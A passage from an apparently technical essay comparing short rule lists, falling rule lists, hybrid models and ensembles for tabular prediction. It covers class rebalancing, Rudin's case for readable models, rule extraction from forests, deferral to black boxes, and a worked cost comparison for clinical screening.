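The explanation is that Babbar and colleagues rebalanced the data, duplicating cases from the minority class wherever the imbalance was substantial so that the models would not become trivial. They do not name the data sets they rebalanced or say whether they also duplicated cases in the test data, but the car data allow a check. Those data contain all 1,728 combinations of six attributes, of which 518 count as acceptable cars. No car with low safety or only two seats is acceptable.

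The list "if safety is not low, acceptable; else not" finds all 518 acceptable cars and wrongly accepts 634 others, for an error of 634/1,728, or 0.367. The published lists are almost exactly this list, since they have an error of 0.376, miss no positives and check about one condition per positive. An algorithm that minimised error on the original data would not have returned it, because always answering "no" has an error of only 0.30. On balanced data, the list has an error of 0.26, while always answering "no" has an error of 0.50. Babbar and colleagues must therefore have balanced the training data. They can't have balanced the test data too, or the published error would be near 0.26.

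The models were therefore trained and scored with different class weights. Balancing the Adult data amounts to training with a positive-class weight of about 3.2, while the test error uses a weight of 1. If Babbar and colleagues treated Adult as they treated the car data, the published figures imply a false positive rate of 35% for the lists and 20% for the trees. At a weight of 3.2, the weighted loss would then be 0.336 for the lists and 0.311 for the trees, against 0.76 for always answering "no", so the lists would achieve 94% of the trees' improvement over that baseline. Most of the 0.086 gap in the table comes from the lists predicting "yes" more often, which the balanced training data favored.

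The gap on the car data is real and has a different cause. An acceptable car needs both more than two seats and adequate safety. A list with one condition per rule can't test for both in its first rule. It also can't start by removing the two-seaters, because a group with no positives may not come before groups with many.

This can be avoided by splitting the two-seaters again, even though the split doesn't change their predictions. Neither branch of the first split then ends in a leaf, so the falling order doesn't restrict the tree. This tree wrongly accepts 250 cars, an error of 0.145, and the published error is 0.141.

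A rule with two conditions would solve the problem without branching. "If the car has more than two seats and its safety is not low" covers 768 cars, of which 67% are acceptable, and it misses no acceptable cars. A falling rule list with this rule makes the same errors as the tree.

Babbar and colleagues also tested longer rules, by adapting Chen and Rudin's random search to rules of up to two conditions. They compared the results with their own one-condition lists on 22 data sets. The longer rules had a lower error on 11 of them and a higher error on 10, but missed fewer positives on 20. They also took more checks to apply. On Adult, a positive case took 4.25 checks on average instead of 1.65. On the car data, the search did not find the two-condition list above and had an error of 0.425, perhaps because its candidate conditions did not include negations such as "not two seats".

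The falling order seems to reduce accuracy less than the restriction to a single path does. When Babbar and colleagues removed the order and kept the branching penalty, average error was higher on 13 of 21 data sets and lower on seven. This comparison favors the falling trees, because the scores average over all the near-optimal models each algorithm returned, and the unrestricted algorithm returned far more of them, many mediocre. Compared with TreeFARMS, an algorithm for sparse trees with no falling order, the falling trees had higher error on 15 of 22 data sets. Most of those gaps were small, but on the mushroom data the falling trees had an error of 0.030 and TreeFARMS had 0.007.

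### The cost of cutting numbers into ranges

Babbar and colleagues compared against an ensemble only on the MIMIC-III intensive-care data, after balancing the numbers of deaths and survivals. The chosen falling rule list classified 66% of test patients correctly, and trees with one to three branches classified 69% to 71% correctly. XGBoost reached 73% on the same yes/no inputs and 78% on the original numeric inputs.

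The form of the model accounts for 7 points of the list's deficit, and turning measurements such as blood pressure into yes/no questions before training accounts for another 5. A study that gives the ensemble the same ranges as the list, as Chen and Rudin probably did, doesn't measure the second loss. Zhao and Welsch found no such loss for a forest on bank data, so the size of the loss evidently depends on the problem. Sorting bank customers into age bands may lose little information, while the exact value of a laboratory test can matter a great deal.

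### Stronger black boxes

The ensembles in these studies are fairly ordinary, and Fumanal-Idocin and Andreu-Perez describe no tuning for theirs. The TabArena benchmark by Erickson and colleagues better shows what users can achieve with more effort. Its 2025 results still place boosted trees among the strongest methods. Neural networks caught up with boosted trees when given more computing time and when several versions of a model were averaged. Combinations of different kinds of model did best overall.

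Tabular foundation models performed best on smaller data sets. The best known is TabPFN, a neural network pretrained on a huge number of synthetic data sets. Given a labelled training set and new cases, it returns class probabilities without further training. The first version was meant for up to 1,000 training cases, the second for up to 10,000, and TabPFN-2.5 for up to 50,000. TabPFN is even harder to interpret than a random forest, because each prediction depends on the whole training set as well as on the network.

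These models could weaken the case for short rule lists where it is strongest, on small data sets. The CORELS list slightly outperformed LightGBM on 100 UK Biobank patients, but LightGBM was trained only on those patients, whereas TabPFN is pretrained on synthetic data. None of the three 2026 studies compares a rule list with a foundation model. In the benchmark by Fumanal-Idocin and Andreu-Perez, 28 of the 30 data sets have fewer than 10,000 cases, so TabPFN would probably have beaten the better rule list by more than the forest's 7 points.

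## Choosing between a rule list, a hybrid and an ensemble

Well-tuned ensembles predicted better than short rule lists on most of the data sets in these studies, by margins that ranged from very small to large. Whether a hospital or bank should still use a rule list depends on how much it gains from being able to read the model. Rudin (2018) argues in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* that for high-stakes decisions this gain is large and the loss in predictive performance is usually close to zero.

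### Rudin's argument and the replies

The argument rests on five premises:

1. On structured data with meaningful inputs, simple models usually predict about as well as complex ones.
2. A separate explanation of a black box does not match what the black box computes.
3. People often have to combine a model's output with facts outside the data, which is hard when they cannot see what the model has already counted.
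4. Complicated models are easy to use wrongly.
5. When the stakes are high, a flawed model costs more than the extra work of building a readable one.

Rudin's most important claim is that readable models can improve accuracy by exposing problems in the data. In a project to predict failures in New York City's electrical grid, the algorithms differed by at most 1% in performance on any fixed version of the data. Reading the models helped the team find errors in the data and false assumptions about how the records arose, and correcting these improved the predictions significantly. The most accurate models in the end were sparse. Rudin therefore objects to comparisons on fixed data sets, which leave out the stage where readability helps most. But a team can also use a readable model to repair its data and then train an ensemble on the repaired version as its final model.

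Rudin's best-known example is a three-rule CORELS list that predicts whether a person will be arrested within two years. It predicts an arrest for men aged 18 to 20, for people aged 21 to 23 with two or three earlier offences, and for anyone with more than three. On data from Broward County, Florida, its true and false positive rates were similar to those of COMPAS, a commercial risk score that US courts use in bail and parole decisions. This result is a strong argument against paying for COMPAS, but it is little evidence about ensembles, because experts designed COMPAS by hand. Rudin notes that COMPAS would probably be readable if its owner published it.

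Wang and Lin argue in *Hybrid Predictive Models* that some loss of predictive performance is often inevitable, especially when readers are diverse or have high standards for readability. The UK Biobank results support this view, since the CORELS list predicted depression much less accurately than LightGBM. Such a loss harms patients whose illness the list misses, and a readable list reduces that harm only if somebody uses it to correct the mistake.

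The premise about explanations is easier to defend. An explanation that matched a black box in every case could replace it, and one that matches in 90% of cases is wrong for one person in ten. This is a good reason not to justify a loan refusal with an after-the-fact explanation, but it is not a reason to avoid an ensemble that a bank uses without explanations, for example to decide whom to phone.

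Rudin's example of outside information is the seriousness of the current crime, which COMPAS does not count. Many judges may not know this, but they could learn it from a published list of inputs, whatever the type of model. Deciding how far to adjust the score is harder, and a readable model helps here because a judge also needs to know how much weight the model gives to related facts.

Rudin points out that COMPAS needs more than 130 inputs, which staff can mistype. If they mistype 1% of inputs, 73% of COMPAS forms will contain at least one error, compared with 3% of forms for a rule list that needs only age, sex and earlier offences. However, one wrong input among 130 will usually change a score less than a wrong age will change the answer of a three-rule list. The comparison also assumes that people type the inputs, but many ensembles read them from existing records.

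Another objection to short lists is that they may explain little. Rudin distinguishes understanding how a model works from understanding how the world works, and a rule list provides only the first. The rule "male and aged 18 to 20" explains why the list predicts an arrest, but it doesn't explain why some young men are arrested and others are not, or identify anything that someone could change. Because many models can fit the same data about equally well, another sample might have produced a list with different variables.

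Margot and Luta (2020) measure this instability in *A New Method to Compare the Interpretability of Rule-based Algorithms*. They fit an algorithm to two separate samples, then divide twice the number of shared rules by the total number of rules in the two results combined. Two six-rule lists with three rules in common score 0.5. A low score is a reason not to read much into any single rule, even if the list predicts well.

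Rudin concedes that readable models take more computation and domain knowledge to build, and that many organisations lack analysts who can build them. She also suggests two policies. The stricter one would ban black boxes for certain high-stakes decisions when a readable model performs equally well. The weaker one would require organisations that introduce black boxes to report how accurate readable methods are on the same task. Neither policy covers cases where the readable model is somewhat worse, which is the usual situation in the benchmarks.

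### Whether people read rule lists well

The benefits of a readable model depend on people reading it correctly. *An empirical evaluation of the comprehensibility of decision table, tree and rule* (2011) reports an experiment with four formats: decision tables, binary trees, ordinary if-then rules, and rules whose conditions combine several variables in a formula. The researchers measured how accurately, quickly and confidently participants solved problems with each format. Decision tables did best on all three measures, and participants also preferred them for ease of use.

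A table shows the outcome for each combination of conditions, so the reader never has to remember which earlier rules failed. But tables grow quickly. The bank's six-rule list uses three age groups and six yes/no questions, so its full table would have 192 rows. Merging rows that lead to the same decision would shorten the table, but probably not to six rows.

Ordering rules seems to make them harder to use. *Forest-ORE* (Haddouchi and Berrado, 2024) cites a 2016 user study by Lakkaraju and colleagues in which people reasoned much more accurately about unordered rule sets than about ordered lists.

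A falling rule list fitted to one value of w avoids much of this trouble, because the order of its rules does not affect the decision. Frost, Lipton and colleagues (2024) make the same point about lists that explain only unfavourable decisions in *Partially Interpretable Models with Guarantees on Coverage and Accuracy*. With such a list, "Your income is too low" is a complete reason for a refusal.

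Xuan, Small and colleagues asked 200 people online what they could and could not learn from various explanations of a model. Easy-to-understand explanations, such as charts of the most important inputs, also led people to draw conclusions the explanations did not support. The study did not test rule lists, but a short list seems open to the same misreading. A doctor might, for example, take a rule's condition to be a cause of the disease.

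These experiments measure how well people answer questions about a model. None of them tests whether doctors who read a rule list make better decisions than doctors who see only an ensemble's score, which a hospital would need to know to decide how much to value readability.

### Rules extracted from an ensemble

One compromise is to train an ensemble and then keep only a few of its rules. Liu and colleagues treat every node in every tree as a possible rule. Their program selects a limited number of nodes and fits a weight to each. It can select a node partway down a tree, which shortens a path of six conditions to a rule with two. Once it selects a node, it cannot select any node below it. With ten rules, their method came close to a 500-tree ensemble at predicting household income.

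Across 25 data sets with numerical outcomes, the method with ten rules typically explained about 10% less of the variance than the full ensemble (the median, as a proportion of the ensemble's score). The method was also used to predict how long 21,023 intensive-care patients would stay, based on 217 inputs from the MIMIC-III database. A single tree explained 21% of the variance, a boosted ensemble of 1,000 trees explained 32%, and ten rules from that ensemble explained 31%.

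The ten rules form a scorecard. A doctor starts from the average stay and adds or subtracts days for each rule that applies. For example, the doctor subtracts 1.82 days if the highest plateau pressure on the ventilator was at most 23.35.

Reading the scorecard also reveals a possible problem with the data. Four of its ten rules use the number of distinct diagnosis codes in the patient's record. Hospitals assign the codes in MIMIC-III for billing after the stay, and long stays tend to collect more of them. If the count comes from those codes, a doctor could not know it during the first 24 hours, and the scores of both the scorecard and the ensemble are too high. Anyone who knows the database could notice this in the scorecard within a minute. They would not find it by reading the ensemble's 8,000 leaves, though a ranking of its inputs might reveal it.

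This method has not yet been tested on rare classes, as the published experiments include no yes-or-no outcomes. It also minimises squared error without giving positives extra weight.

Forest-ORE, a classification method by Haddouchi and Berrado, takes all the rules from a random forest, discards the weak ones, and uses a mixed-integer program to choose a small set of short rules that overlap little. They report that the result is competitive with the forest on 36 data sets. The program keeps overall accuracy above a limit and requires the rules to cover nearly all cases, leaving out a few that are hard to explain. Both settings need care when positives are rare. If 2% of cases are positive and the program may leave 2% uncovered, it could leave out every positive.

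In *CORTEX*, Kopanja, Savić and Longo (2025) fit a decision tree to a trained model's predictions, using a matrix that sets the penalty for each kind of mistake, and turn each path through the tree into a rule. They applied the method to neural networks trained on eight data sets and compared it with five other extraction methods. CORTEX tended to produce fewer and shorter rules, and it performed competitively with the other tree-based methods. It works for any model, so a user could apply it to a forest, though they did not test that.

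If a hospital makes decisions with the neural network and uses the rules only to explain them, Rudin's objection to unfaithful explanations applies. Faithfulness is usually measured as the share of cases where the rules and the model agree, which is also a weak measure under class imbalance. If an ensemble flags 5% of patients, a rule that always predicts "no" agrees with it for 95% of patients but explains none of its alarms. If the hospital instead makes decisions with the rules, their agreement with the network no longer matters, and the hospital should test them on real outcomes like any other rule set.

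### Lists that pass some cases to a black box

A hybrid model uses rules for some cases and a black box for the rest. *Learning Hybrid Interpretable Models* (2023) describes the trade-off between accuracy and transparency as part of researchers' collective imagination rather than a measured quantity. A user can measure this trade-off in a hybrid by varying the share of cases the rules decide and recording the accuracy each time.

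Frost and colleagues fit such a list after training the black box:

1. Collect candidate rules, each with an output and up to three conditions.
2. Among the rules that still cover enough undecided cases, choose the one with the lowest share of mistakes.
3. Remove the cases it covers and repeat until the list covers the desired share.
4. Send every remaining case to the black box.

A rule list gives everyone who meets the same rule the same answer, unless an earlier rule applies to them. This is not true of most after-the-fact explanations. Frost and colleagues also prove that if some list has k rules, covers a share c of the cases and makes mistakes on a share b of those, their algorithm can find a list with at most 4k rules, coverage of at least c/2 and a mistake rate of at most 4b. Its rules may be longer, because each may combine up to k conditions of the original kind.

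They tested the method on 13 data sets, with ten random splits each. The table shows seven of them.

| Data set | Black box accuracy | Hybrid accuracy | Cases decided by rules | Rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heart disease | 82.1% | 81.9% | 12.4% | 1 |
| Mushrooms | 100% | 100% | 26.5% | 1 |
| Bank, with call duration | 91.7% | 91.1% | 66.6% | 14 |
| Spam | 95.6% | 94.4% | 90.6% | 20 |
| FICO (credit) | 72.3% | 72.1% | 98.4% | 28 |
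| Bank, without call duration | 89.9% | 89.8% | 99.1% | 9 |
| COMPAS (reoffending) | 66.8% | 66.6% | 99.9% | 15 |

On average, the hybrid lost 0.2 percentage points of accuracy and its rules decided 68.6% of cases. The loss is small partly because Frost and colleagues chose the longest list whose validation error was within 0.5 points of the black box's, so the coverage is more informative than the loss. On the reoffending and credit data, the rules handled almost everyone with hardly any loss, as Rudin would predict, though this took 15 and 28 rules. On the heart data, they could replace the black box for only one patient in eight.

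*Partially Interpretable Decision Trees* (Schwartz, Berton and van Erven, 2026) uses trees instead of lists. Its simplest method fits an ordinary tree and then decides for each leaf whether to defer to a black box. It defers if the black box's error rate in that leaf, plus a penalty λ for each unexplained case, is lower than the error rate of the leaf's majority label. Raising λ makes the model defer less.

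They also compared their trees with Frost and colleagues' lists on the same 13 data sets, scoring both over the whole range of coverage instead of at one point. They found no evidence of a difference. On the four largest data sets, the gap was at most 0.4 points in either direction. On average, the trees scored 0.6 to 1.0 points higher, depending on how they chose their splits, and the largest of these gaps is more than twice its standard error. But the advantage came from small data sets, where results vary a lot between splits of the data. A user can therefore choose between a list and a tree mainly by which is easier to read.

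### Deferring when positives are rare

Both hybrid methods weight missed positives and false alarms equally, which is a problem when positives are rare. In the bank data without call duration, always answering "no" is 88.7% accurate. The black box is only 1.2 points more accurate than that and the hybrid 1.1, so a coverage of 99.1% mainly shows that most clients are easy to reject.

Two of Schwartz and colleagues' data sets, on thyroid disease and software defects, have 6.1% and 6.9% positives. All their methods reached 93.9% and 93.1% accuracy on these, with no cases deferred. Always answering "no" would give the same accuracy, so the models apparently find no positives, even though they look accurate and fully interpretable.

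Frost and colleagues' search also tends to choose "no" rules when positives are rare, because those rules are wrong least often. The rules would then clear the low-risk cases, and the black box would raise nearly all the alarms. That could suit a clinic that wants to explain why it sent most people home, but a bank that has to justify its fraud accusations would do better to allow only "yes" rules.

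The weighted loss removes part of the problem. Suppose a leaf covers 2,000 cases with 30 positives, and w = 20. Answering "no" gives a loss of 600, and answering "yes" gives 1,970. If the black box finds 20 of the positives with 150 false alarms, deferring gives a loss of 350 plus λ for each case, so it is best if λ is below 0.125. Without the weights, "no" makes 30 mistakes and the black box makes 160, so the tree would never defer here. Neither team tested this weighted version.

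### A worked choice

Suppose a clinic screens 10,000 people, of whom 200 (2%) are ill, and considers one missed illness as bad as 20 false alarms. Its rule list finds 70% of the ill people and its ensemble finds 75%, both with a false positive rate of 10%.

| Model | Missed illnesses | False alarms | Weighted cost | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rule list | 60 | 980 | 2,180 | 89.6% |
| Ensemble | 50 | 980 | 1,980 | 89.7% |
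| Always "no" | 200 | 0 | 4,000 | 98.0% |

The list misses ten more people, which adds 200 units to the weighted cost, or 0.02 per person screened. It still achieves 90% of the ensemble's improvement over always answering "no". If Rudin's weaker policy required the clinic to report only accuracy, the two models would look almost identical and the report would not show the ten additional missed cases. Under her stricter policy, a regulator might ban the ensemble based on accuracy but allow it based on weighted costs.

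To prefer the list, the clinic must expect its readability to be worth at least 200 units. For example, the list would break even if seeing which rule applied let doctors correctly dismiss 200 of the 980 false alarms without dismissing anyone who is ill. That is about one false alarm in five, which seems a lot to expect from reading a rule. Doctors may also be able to dismiss some of the ensemble's false alarms using their own knowledge of the patient, so only the additional dismissals they could make with the list count toward the 200.

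Readability may also be valuable in itself, because patients can get a reason and auditors can check the rules. If that were the list's only benefit, a reason for each of the 1,120 people it flags would have to be worth about 0.18 of a false alarm for the list to break even. If reasons matter equally for everyone screened, the break-even value is 0.02 of a false alarm per person, which is the λ in Schwartz and colleagues' method.

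A hybrid can be the best choice at intermediate values of λ. Suppose its rules decide 70% of cases, about the average coverage in Frost and colleagues' experiments, and that it closes half of the gap in missed illnesses between the rule list and the ensemble. Each total in the table is the cost of the extra missed illnesses plus λ times the number of unexplained cases.

| Model | Extra missed illnesses | Unexplained cases | Total at λ = 0.01 | Total at λ = 0.02 | Total at λ = 0.05 |
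|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rule list | 10 | 0 | 200 | 200 | 200 |
| Hybrid | 5 | 3,000 | 130 | 160 | 250 |
| Ensemble | 0 | 10,000 | 100 | 200 | 500 |

With these numbers, the ensemble is best when λ is below 0.014, the hybrid between 0.014 and 0.033, and the list above that. The clinic should choose λ before it sees the results, because otherwise it could pick a value that justifies the model it already prefers. It should also ask patients, since most of the people who want reasons are not among the ten who would go undiagnosed.

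The gap of ten is uncertain. Suppose the clinic measured it on 200 ill people, with 20 found only by the ensemble and 10 found only by the list. The 95% interval for the gap runs from about −1 to 21 people, so the list's extra cost could be anything from nothing to about 400 units per 10,000 people screened. With 800 ill people and the same proportions, the interval for the extra cost would run from about 90 to 310 units.
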